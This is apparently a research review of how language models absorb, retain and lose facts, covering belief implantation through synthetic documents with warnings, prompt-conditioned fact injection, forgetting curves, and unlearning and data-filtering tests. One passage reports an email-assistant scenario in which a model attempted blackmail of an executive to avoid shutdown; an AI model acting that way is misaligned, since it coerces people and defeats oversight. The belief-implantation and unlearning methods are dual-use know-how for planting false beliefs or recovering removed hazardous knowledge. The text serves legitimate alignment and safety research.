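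A prompt can hold far fewer documents than a training set, so the two conditions also differ in the number of documents. But that difference alone can't explain why the answers changed in the wrong direction, because the training set also contained more warnings.

### Which wordings the model learned

Mayne and colleagues also tried four other labels, including one that called the claim fictional and one that gave it a 3% chance of being true. With each label, belief in the smaller Qwen model still rose from an average of 12.0% to above 97%. A model trained on these documents therefore does not learn how likely a claim is, even when they state the probability.

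Corrections worked better. When the documents also said what really happened, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, belief was 39.9%. Belief was highest for the more plausible claims.

The most effective change was to put the negation inside the claim. For two of the claims, the researchers generated new documents that called the claim a myth and included sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." Belief fell to 0% for one claim and 7% for the other. The two ways of negating a claim had very different effects in training, although, as a commenter on the paper pointed out, a rational reader has no reason to treat "the following is false: X is Y" differently from "X is not Y".

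The 7% came from the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. After training on documents that denied this, the model also denied it when answering open-ended questions, but still tended to fill in blanks with "dentist". The documents rejected the claim but still linked the name to the word. When the researchers left words related to dentistry out of the loss, belief fell to 1.6%. A cloze test alone could therefore make a correctly learned denial look like a false belief.

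Warnings also failed to stop some models from learning bad behaviour. Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning that models should not respond this way. It gave misaligned answers about as often as a model trained without the warnings, especially on questions close to the training examples. This did not happen in every model. In an online discussion of the results, Ivanov estimates that warnings prevented roughly 20–80% of the effect in these experiments, much more than they did for factual claims.

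In a small follow-up, *gabeorosan's Shortform* found that a model mostly ignored outright denial of a claim but believed the claim much less when the document named a known fiction author or quoted a doubtful expert. Another user objected that the test used only one claim, so the model might have learned to disbelieve that claim without learning to heed such framings in general. gabeorosan agreed that this and differences in phrasing explained much of the result. A test of warnings therefore needs several claims, with the same wording applied to each.

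### Why training favours the claim

Ordinary next-word training does not require a model to believe what it predicts. A model could learn that documents with a certain kind of warning go on to describe Sheeran's victory, and still deny the victory when a user asks. Mayne and colleagues tested whether training could produce such a model, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

The experiment had two phases:

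1. They finetuned the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents full of warnings, together with answers to 150 open-ended questions about the claim. The original model had written the answers, which either denied the eruption or did not mention it.
2. They removed the questions and answers and continued training on the documents.

After the first phase, the model denied the claim but predicted the documents well. Its average loss on documents it had not trained on fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as for a model trained without the extra answers. So believing the claim did not help predict the text. But once the extra answers were removed from training, the model's belief in the claim rose quickly.

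The researchers conclude that models have an *inductive bias* towards treating the claim as true, meaning that training tends to reach this solution even though another fits the documents equally well. The experiment supports this conclusion and rules out the explanation that a model has to believe the claim to predict the text. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not explain where the bias comes from.

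One commenter suggested that the narrowness of the training data causes this. In pretraining, a model that predicted Sheeran's victory everywhere would do worse on the many documents that name the real winner, but nothing in a finetuning set about one false claim penalises that mistake. One of the researchers recalled an unpublished result that fits this explanation. When half the documents supported a claim and the other half negated it within the sentence that stated it, belief in the more egregious claims was near 0% after training.

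Text that comes before the claim in a training example can also keep a model from learning it. *New News* reports that models learned the news from training on questions and answers about it, but learned almost nothing when the news item was placed before those questions and answers. The paper calls this *contextual shadowing* and suggests that a model that has just read the news can already predict the answers, so training on them changes its weights very little. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar effect in a short experiment that they left out of their paper. They put a paragraph describing the false claim in the user's message, excluded it from the loss, and trained the model to produce the document as its reply. This prevented the model from adopting the belief at all.

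A warning tells the model that the claim is false, but the model still has to learn to predict the claim's details. A paragraph that already contains those details leaves the model much less to learn. If this explanation is right, having the details in context protects the model even without a disclaimer.

### What the result means for SDF

One reply to the paper argued that SDF now seems to work for surprising reasons, which makes it less robust and less likely to keep working. Documents that explicitly deny a false fact implant it almost as well as documents that assert it, so persuasion can't be the whole explanation. A later model that took account of warnings during training might also take account of other signs that a document was unreliable, including signs that it was synthetic.

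This is still a prediction. One of the researchers described an early example of a model resisting a claim it was trained on. The researchers had trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about an earthquake destroying San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning but dismissed it as fiction, such as the plot of a disaster film, although the documents had not called it fictional. The researcher later thought the learning rate had probably been too low, so the model may have dismissed the earthquake more because of weak training than good judgment.

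Others doubted that the effect extends to pretraining, because models have trained on the Harry Potter novels and still describe Harry Potter as fictional. One of the researchers replied that this is a poor test, since many other documents describe the books as fiction. Retracted scientific papers are closer to the experiment, because journals often leave the text unchanged and add a notice at the top. In rough early tests, some models gave a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, yet identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. These results are hard to interpret, because the models may also have trained on copies from before the retraction.

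The training method might matter too. Mayne and colleagues used LoRA and found stable results across ranks up to 64. Commenters wanted tests with full finetuning and with lower learning rates on more varied data, and the researchers agreed that these were worth trying. Ivanov notes that fewer training steps weakened the effect for documents with repeated warnings, and expects later studies to find somewhat smaller effects, as often happens after a striking first result.

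*We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* treats the failure as part of a wider problem. Developers sometimes train a model to behave in a certain way only when the prompt contains a password or gives permission, and the behaviour may then appear without either. In each case, the model learns the content of the training example but does not fully learn the condition attached to it. This view does not explain why permission in a prompt usually works fairly well while warnings about false claims usually don't, a difficulty the post acknowledges. One of the researchers proposed that a disclaimer limits how far a lesson spreads to other behaviour but doesn't limit how well the model learns the text itself. That would fit the weaker results for misbehaving assistants, though nobody in the exchange had tested it directly.

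### Training a model to accept what its prompt says

SDF requires a new round of training for every set of false facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as something it had already learned. They call the method *prompt-conditioned SDF*.

Each training example begins with a one-sentence fact inside a tag in the system prompt, followed by a document that assumes the fact is true. The loss excludes the tag, as in the standard SDF recipe. But here the tag contains the fact and changes with the subject, so a model trained on enough subjects can learn to write as if whatever is in the tag were true.

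The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas. They trained their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, on roughly 500 documents for each of about 1,000 facts. They included documents about true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact. Without these requests, the model often went along with false facts even when there was no tag.

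An LLM judge measured success by reading both the answer and the reasoning before it. A response counted towards the *belief rate* only if the model acted as though the fact were true and never gave the tag or system prompt as its source. A response such as "the provided facts state that Apple was founded in 1995" didn't count, because the model is reporting what it has read. In one test, the original Qwen3-8B went along with the tagged fact in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of its responses did so without citing the prompt.

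On simple questions about facts absent from training, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 other facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1, a trend that must flatten because the rate cannot exceed 1. Each fact had 100 documents, so training on more facts also meant training on more documents. The variety of facts probably mattered more, because in a separate experiment with 40 facts, increasing the documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the belief rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

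The same generator produced the training and test facts, which made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000, compared with a rise from about 0.54 to about 0.76 on the researchers' own facts.

The model has learned a rule for using the tag, but the tagged fact is still not parametric knowledge, because the model has no source for it without the tag. By the usual definition, this is an open-book test, although the model's answers read like closed-book answers.

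### Where the method falls short

The model did almost as well as models trained on the fact through ordinary SDF when answering questions about the fact's consequences and making rough numerical estimates. It was more likely than those models to abandon the false fact when challenged. After a user questioned its answer twice, it still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

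Putting the fact in a tag was also weak for events after the training cutoff, although ordinary SDF implants such claims easily. The model has no other information about these events, so it tends to attribute the fact to the prompt.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the tagged facts after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them. But its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2, because it usually cited the prompt. Measuring only whether it used the facts would not have revealed this.

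The researchers then tried to stop the smaller model from citing the prompt. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for acting on the fact without naming its source. This raised the belief rate to the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. It also raised the share of conversations in which the model withstood two challenges, from 47% to 55%.

Sutradhar and Roger warn that these gains are hard to trust because the reward was nearly the same as the measure. Training may have stopped the model from mentioning the tag without changing how it treated the fact. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped writing any reasoning and achieved a belief rate of 1.0. It had no opportunity to cite the prompt, so the perfect score was weak evidence of belief.

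### What the activations showed

For evidence beyond the model's words, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which had found no sign of doubt when ordinary SDF models considered their own implanted facts. They looked at the point where the tag closed and counted how many of the ten words most strongly suggested by the activations were terms such as "false" or "mistaken". The averages over the middle layers were:

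| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, and used in its training | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, and not used in its training | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The prompt-conditioned model showed barely more sign of falsehood for false facts than for true ones. Results were similar with a new lens fitted to each trained model, in case training had changed the activations so that a lens made for the original model no longer worked.

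The low count is harder to interpret because the tag also lowered the count for plainly false statements. When the researchers put these statements in the system prompt without the tag, the trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34 falsity words. With the same statements inside the tag, the average was at most 0.01. The model may represent tagged statements as known truths, or it may have learned not to check anything inside the tag. Before reinforcement learning, the readout also failed to predict which facts the model would defend when challenged. Afterwards, it predicted this moderately well, and the model was less likely to defend facts with more signs of falsehood.

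### Varying the source while keeping the text fixed

Neither an open-book score nor the confident tone of an answer can show what a model will say after training on the text.

The share-closed formula shows how badly one score can stand in for the other. Using belief in Mayne and colleagues' claims as the score gives

(88.6 − 2.5) / (15.3 − 2.5) = 6.7,

so training seems to have closed 670% of the gap. The formula assumes that reading and training push the answers towards the same target, and here they did not. For documents with warnings, it is better to report agreement with the claim separately for each condition.

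A suitable experiment uses the same document, including any warning, for both training and reading. The researcher asks the same questions of a model that was not trained on the document, with and without the document in its prompt, and of a model that was trained on it, without the document in its prompt. Repeating all three tests with the warning removed shows whether the warning affects the answers after reading, after training or both. For an invented town, one version of the document might say "Settlers founded Orrisdene in 1823" under a notice that the article is false, and another might say "Settlers did not found Orrisdene in 1823."

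Varying where the text appears in the prompt is also useful. Sutradhar and Roger did this in a scenario where an email assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They took the larger prompt-conditioned model after reinforcement learning and told it that the situation was real, putting the same text in the tag, the system prompt or the user's message. The model attempted blackmail in 8, 13 and 20 of 120 trials respectively, compared with 13 without the text. No placement clearly changed the rate, so the tag had no demonstrated advantage over an ordinary prompt here, although it had worked well in the belief tests.

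## How long a learned fact lasts

Most of the tests so far took place soon after the model trained on the fact. A model in use usually goes through further training on conversations or newer documents, and each change to its weights can disturb what they already store. To measure how long a fact lasts, a researcher inserts documents about it at a known point in training, continues training on text that doesn't mention the fact, and repeats a closed-book test at intervals.

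The *immediate gain* is the rise in the score from just before the documents to its peak just after them, and the *later loss* is the fall from that peak. The *retained share* is the part of the gain that is left:

retained share = (score now − score before) / (peak score − score before).

Suppose a model correctly answers 2% of questions about Orrisdene and other made-up towns before training on documents about them, 62% just afterwards, and 17% after 10,000 more steps on web text. The immediate gain is 60 points and the later loss is 45, so the retained share is 15/60, or 25%. A second model, trained the same way but without the documents, should take the same tests as a control.

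### The forgetting curve

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, ran an early controlled version of this experiment. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the pretraining of OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3. The model trained on some passages ten times word for word, on others in ten different wordings, and on the rest once. Repeat exposures came 100 steps apart. Ordinary pretraining then continued for 1,500 steps, or about six billion tokens.

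Each test was a sentence with its last few words missing. Some sentences came straight from the passage, others reworded it, and the hardest required the model to combine several statements from the passage. Chang and colleagues recorded the log-probability of the missing words, which can reveal a gain too small to change the model's answer. They used the highest value within 50 steps of each exposure, because the training algorithm spreads the effect of a document over several steps.

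The log-probability jumped after each exposure and sank until the next, so the model learned a fact only by gaining more each time than it lost in between. After the last exposure, the retained share fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

fall in retained share ≈ *a* log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁),

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are two points after the peak. The constant *a* is the share of the original gain that disappears with each tenfold increase in further training. For the seven-billion-parameter model, its values were:

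| Test sentence | Identical passages, after 500 billion tokens of pretraining | Paraphrases, after 500 billion | Identical passages, after 1.5 trillion | Paraphrases, after 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combining statements | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

A logarithmic curve has no fixed half-life. *ForgetBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that receive a long series of edits, defines a half-life as the number of edits after which accuracy falls to half its initial level. On a logarithmic curve, this describes only the first halving. If *a* is 0.25, going from 50% retained to 25% takes nine times as many steps as the initial fall to 50%.

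Chang and colleagues conclude that paraphrases slow forgetting, but the evidence is mixed. The advantage is small in most rows and reverses in one, and the one-billion-parameter model forgot some of the paraphrased passages faster. Each condition also used a different set of 40 passages. Identical repetition produced larger jumps on all three kinds of sentence, but the model ended the run at about the same level in both conditions.

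If extended, the fitted lines reach zero retention between about 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens after the last exposure. Chang and colleagues suggest that if a fact's appearances are further apart than this, its probability never builds up enough for the model to state it, however long pretraining lasts. But the measurements cover only about six billion tokens, so the threshold is extrapolated far beyond the data.

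Forgetting was faster when the researchers cut the number of documents in each training step by a factor of 16, and the estimated point of complete loss came dozens of times sooner. They also reset the training algorithm's running averages for this test, which may have affected the result. Finetuning normally uses small batches too, so a fact learned that way may fade sooner than the table suggests. The researchers did not check what the model would answer, so the study does not show when a correct answer turns into a wrong one.

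### Why a test at the end of training can mislead

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tracked real documents through the 50-billion-token training stage that follows the main pretraining of OLMo 2 1B. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the official one, which had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

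Without the held-out documents, a researcher would have overstated the effect of inserting a paper almost threefold. The log-probability of research papers that neither model had trained on was 0.042 per token higher in the treated model, apparently because it had trained on so many similar papers. Inserting a particular paper once added only another 0.023. FictionalQA had the same problem with its withheld events.

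In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted once still had a retained share of 68% when the model had trained for another 1,000–2,000 updates. The share had dropped to 39% by the time of 4,000–6,000 updates, and only 19% was left at 12,000–16,000. The first of these figures is much higher than Chang and colleagues' result, in which the fitted lines leave only a quarter to a third of the gain after 1,500 steps. The two results are not directly comparable, because Banaei and colleagues saved the model only every 1,000 updates. Their first reading therefore came about 495 updates late on average, after the steepest part of the fall. A retained share depends heavily on how soon after the exposure the researcher measures the peak.

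Testing only the finished model would have missed the forgetting, because documents inserted near the start of this stage affected the final model about as much as those inserted near the end. The learning rate fell steadily to zero during the stage, so early documents produced a peak of 0.084 and kept 21% of it, while late ones produced a peak of 0.022 and kept 82%, leaving about 0.018 in both cases.

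After the full official post-training recipe, 89% of the remaining average effect was still present, although it had shifted considerably between documents. These figures are based on the probability of a document's text, not on answers to questions, and that difference could matter a good deal. When Banaei and colleagues scored some papers in a version with different formatting, the effect was only about 35% as large, so much of it may reflect memory of the exact text rather than the facts in it.

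Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, also found that the probability a model assigns to a batch of text spikes after the model trains on it and then falls back. To try to counteract this forgetting, they used a program that checked the probability of a set of invented facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often those facts would appear in later training data. At the end of a run of 210 billion tokens, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about the facts. Researchers therefore have to report how many times the model saw a fact, how those exposures were spaced, and how much training followed.

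### Repetition, corpus size and timing

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues varied these conditions in full pretraining runs. They trained models of one and eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each "standard" model has a "perturbed" partner trained on the same text plus book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each of these added texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the insertions made up less than 0.1% of the data.

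More repetitions led to better recall, and the larger models needed fewer of them. With 16 repetitions, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens filled in missing details of a biography with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained enough of the rest. With the same number of repetitions, models trained on 500 billion tokens remembered less on almost every test. This fits Chang and colleagues' account, because a larger corpus puts more unrelated text between repetitions.

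Six more one-billion-parameter models received the insertions during only part of training. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model did not remember them, although earlier checkpoints had. When they all came in the last quarter, the model remembered more than if they had been spread over the whole run.

This seems to contradict Banaei and colleagues, who found that the time of insertion made little difference by the end. They got that result because a large early peak and heavy later forgetting happened to cancel out, and they warn that this would not happen with every learning-rate schedule. Another difference is that Wei and colleagues inserted text from the start of pretraining, whereas OLMo 2 had already trained on four trillion tokens. A researcher can't assume that either pattern will hold for another training run.

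The perturbed models were also sensitive to the format of the test. When a question appeared in one format during training and another at test time, more repetitions could lower the score. A retention test that only reuses the training text won't detect this, so it is worth also asking reworded questions at every interval.

### How often a fact has to appear

Real facts recur throughout pretraining, so a model's knowledge of them depends on the balance between new exposures and forgetting. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of about 170 to 430 million parameters on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. For facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, accuracy ranged from 26% to 33%, and the larger version of each design did better than the smaller one. For more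 common facts, accuracy ranged from 79% to 89%, and the larger versions had no clear advantage.

They fitted the chance of a correct answer after *x* mentions with the curve

accuracy ≈ 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^*α*,

where a higher *α* means that a model learns more from each mention. The best model had an *α* of 0.12, which gives 34% accuracy after 10 mentions, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase removes only about a quarter of the remaining errors. NanoKnow showed a similar dependence on frequency in larger models, and Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, report that frequency was the main driver of improvement in OLMo-7B across languages.

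Accuracy for the rarer facts levelled off fairly early in training. However, counts from real text are weaker evidence about forgetting than controlled insertions, because a sentence can mention an aircraft and a company without saying that the company built the aircraft, and common facts may also be easier to guess.

### Later training on other facts

A model that has learned a fact from augmented articles or SDF may soon be trained on further facts, which could weaken its recall of the first. Lin and colleagues' model recalled its original Wikipedia pages less well after they added documents about other pages. Wang and colleagues, however, found that implanted facts survived finetuning on mathematical reasoning. Neither result gives a retention curve, and it is still unclear how well a fact taught with tens of thousands of SDF documents would last through a long run of ordinary training.

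The closest evidence comes from much smaller training sets. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models twenty invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the four-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen when trained on repeated statements, and 46% when trained on varied examples. For a second set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

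It would be natural to conclude that varied examples store a fact more durably. To check, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, and chose the kind of training separately for each stage. Accuracy on the first fact was then:

| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
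| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Retention of the first fact differed by about 38 points depending on how the model learned the later ones, but how it learned the first fact made no clear difference. Careful augmentation may therefore do little to protect a fact from a crude finetuning run later. One possible reason is that repeating a single sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied text. The experiment did not control for this.

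Other training methods did not solve the problem. Models trained to imitate answers produced with the fact in the prompt, much as in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, scored 13–31% on earlier facts after the full sequence of twenty. Forcing each new LoRA correction to use different directions from the previous ones raised the score on a harder subset of questions from 44.4% to 46.7%.

### Lost, or harder to retrieve

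A falling closed-book score may mean only that the model has become worse at reading questions or writing answers. Repeating the open-book test at the same intervals can rule this out. If the model in the invented example still answers about 90% of the questions when it has a passage, poor reading cannot explain the fall in its closed-book score from 62% to 17%. Some passages should be about towns that the model never trained on, because traces left in the weights could help it answer questions about the other towns.

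O'Neill and colleagues ran a test of this kind with facts they had never taught the model. With the fact in the prompt, accuracy on questions that required using it fell from 83.3% to 73.9% after twenty rounds of training on varied examples. Some of the apparent forgetting was therefore a general decline, but a drop of about nine points is too small to explain why the model missed more than half of the questions about earlier facts. Its average score on a small set of mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting questions fell further, from 81.0% to 62.3%.

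General tests like these need careful averaging. *InstructReplay* (2026) scores the learning of new facts separately from the loss of general ability. It averages the declines on five standard tests and counts any improvement as zero, so that a gain in coding can't offset a loss in mathematics. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also corrects its measure of forgetting for guessing, because a model that guesses right before training and wrong afterwards would otherwise appear to have forgotten a fact.

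Even a steady open-book score doesn't show whether the fact is gone from the weights. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which a model taught by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact. The probability of the sentence stating that fact was still well above its original value, and a median of 69% of the rise in log-probability remained. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. In many of these cases, the model seems to have retrieved the wrong fact rather than none.

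This is suggestive, but the measure follows one sentence per fact and doesn't subtract any general rise in the probability of similar sentences. Such a rise was large for the research papers in Banaei and colleagues' study. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the model could be made to give the lost answers again. One way to try would be to restore the text around a fact, using Calderon and colleagues' method. Another would be to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and see whether the rest come back. Researchers mostly use this second test on knowledge they have tried to remove.

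## Testing whether a fact has been removed

Suppose a developer does not want a model to know that settlers founded Orrisdene in 1823, and the model duly fails the closed-book question. There are four ways this could have come about:

| What happened | Likely closed-book answer | Is "1823" still in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned: the developer kept the documents out of training | "I don't know", or a guess | No |
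| Suppressed: later training stopped the model from giving the year | "I don't know", or a guess | Yes |
| Overwritten: later training taught the model 1847 | "1847" | Perhaps |
| Erased: later training removed the year | "I don't know", or a guess | No |

The model scores zero in every row. A consistent wrong answer such as 1847 suggests overwriting, but the other three cases can look identical to one another. The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further, and a little training may bring back a suppressed fact.

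Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of erasure. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method. The method has erased the answer if

*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Imagine training the same model many times, with a different founding year for Orrisdene each time, and then applying the method. If it works, nobody who inspects the final weights can do better than guess which year the documents contained. The definition only suits facts that are impossible to guess, and checking it directly would take far too many training runs, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

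### Filtered models with and without the abstract

The surest way to keep a fact out of a model is never to train on it. O'Brien and colleagues built their biology filter from a list of 6,178 specialist terms that a language model extracted from papers on the topic. The strong version removed every document containing two or more of the terms. This was about 8% of the documents in pretraining and 9% of those in a final training stage of 50 billion tokens. The weak version did the same in pretraining, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept many of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the models' scores on general tests barely changed.

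The researchers then tested whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when given it. They took 1,000 abstracts from a collection of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract but a non-expert could not. To make the right answer harder to guess, the researchers chose its position themselves and told Claude to avoid making it the longest option. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model answered every question with and without the abstract.

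The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them. The filtered models might have stored the facts without being able to recall them, but the researchers controlled the training data, which makes it much more likely that the models lacked the facts.

The closed-book result may overstate how well the filter worked, because the questions came from the same collection of papers as the filter's list of terms. The filter could have missed documents that describe the same facts in plainer language, and the test might not have detected what the models learned from them.

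The filtered models' open-book scores fell slightly short of the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model does best when it can combine knowledge from training with knowledge supplied in the prompt. The questions may also have required background that the filter had removed, since Claude was instructed to write questions that took deep understanding and solid background knowledge to answer, even with the paper at hand.

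### Circuit-breaking

*Circuit-breaking* acts on a model that has already learned the topic. It trains LoRA adapters in several layers to scramble the model's activations on that topic and leave its other activations alone. Training pushes the new activations *h*′ towards the original activations *h* on ordinary text. On text about the unwanted topic, it pushes *h* · *h*′ towards zero, so that the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones.

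Models with circuit-breaking did badly on the biology questions even with the abstract in the prompt, although the unfiltered model could answer the same questions from the same abstracts. Circuit-breaking had evidently disrupted how the models handled the topic, whether the information came from the weights or from the prompt. The open-book score therefore can't show whether the facts are still stored.

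O'Brien and colleagues tested for remaining knowledge by training the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the topic. The biology scores of the models with circuit-breaking soon rose again, so their weights must still have held much of the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change. When the researchers instead trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, their scores improved but remained below the unfiltered model's.

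If a model's weights are public, filtering makes it harder to get the knowledge from the model alone, but the model can still explain a document that a user supplies. This may add only limited danger when the document is easy to find, since the user could read it without the model. Circuit-breaking also prevents the model from using the document, but only until somebody retrains the model. Combining the two gave the broadest protection. However, no model withstood being trained further on the relevant papers and then questioned with the abstracts supplied.

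A company that keeps its weights private could filter the knowledge out of its model and give trusted users access to a database of the missing documents, which the model could still read.

Filtering may also work only for precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from its training data. The model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests than an unfiltered model was. The researchers suspect this is because a model doesn't need particular facts to produce toxic text or try to comply with a harmful request.

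### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out documents on a topic and also used some of them to train against that topic. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed the documents most related to it from a web collection, up to 20% of the collection's tokens. They then trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of *gradient ascent* on some of the removed documents, moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss instead of lowering it.

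To see how well the suppression lasted, they finetuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. They counted the tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained without filtering. The largest models gave these results:

| Method | Extra loss on medical answers before finetuning | Finetuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|---|
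| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 1.0 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is applied after pretraining and pushes the model's activations on the unwanted topic towards a random direction. The RMU model performed worst on medicine before finetuning, but it caught up after finetuning on 0.15 million tokens. The suppressed model needed about 14 times as many tokens.

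A change to the training algorithm also suggests that a model's loss before finetuning is a poor guide to how long the suppression will last. The algorithm keeps running averages of past adjustments, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. When they used shared averages in a 224-million-parameter model, its extra loss on medical papers was 25.2, compared with 8.1 for separate averages. But the model with shared averages was easier to retrain. It needed 2.5 times as much finetuning as filtering alone, while the model with separate averages needed 3.4 times as much.

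The advantage of suppression over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1.03 billion. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of what the largest model saw in pretraining, and every method failed within the budget the researchers allowed.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind after 300 million tokens, whereas filtering alone lost its effect after 0.1 million in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. The models and topics differ, but the different measures probably explain much of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical papers well, which it can partly do by learning their style and vocabulary. In longer finetuning runs, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering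 alone.

Glarou and Jaggi do not establish whether a suppressed model contains less medical knowledge or stores it in a way that slows later learning. Finetuning on medical papers can't distinguish these possibilities, because a model that catches up may have recovered old knowledge or learned it from the papers.

### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining a model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. Their procedure has five steps:

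1. Choose 785 facts that the model knows, none of which helps anyone to guess another.
2. Divide them into five groups of 157.
3. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
4. Retrain the model on four of the groups, or 628 facts.
5. Test it on the 157 facts in the remaining group.

If unlearning has only taught the model to withhold this kind of answer, retraining on 628 facts may undo that habit for the other 157. If unlearning has erased the facts, the model should have to guess those 157, because the retraining data doesn't contain them.

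The researchers measured the result with

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining),

with both accuracies taken on the 157 held-out facts. Retraining the original model too allows for any benefit from practice with the test format.

They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on other text, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from pretraining and included the years of twentieth-century events and the answers to general exam questions and questions from WMDP. When they limited the loss of other knowledge to 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. In one test, they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates.

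The recovery rate includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions. A model that knew nothing would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% would score 52.8%, which is still far from erasure because it keeps 79% of the original's accuracy above chance.

### Why the facts must be independent

If the retraining data says that Orrisdene celebrated its bicentenary in 2023, a model with no memory of when the town was founded could still work out 1823 when a held-out question asks for the date. A researcher would then mistake this inference for a recovered fact. Deeb and Roger therefore removed WMDP questions that relied on the same information as others, and grouped the exam subjects so that closely related ones stayed together.

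The researchers invented people and gave them random birth years so that one set of facts would certainly be independent. To check this, they took a model that had never been trained on these facts and retrained it on four of the five groups. Its best score on the fifth was 31.2%, not far above chance.

They used the same kind of data to test whether retraining could expose knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unwanted birthdays and was 82% on birthdays the model was supposed to keep. After retraining, accuracy on the held-out unwanted birthdays rose to 83%.

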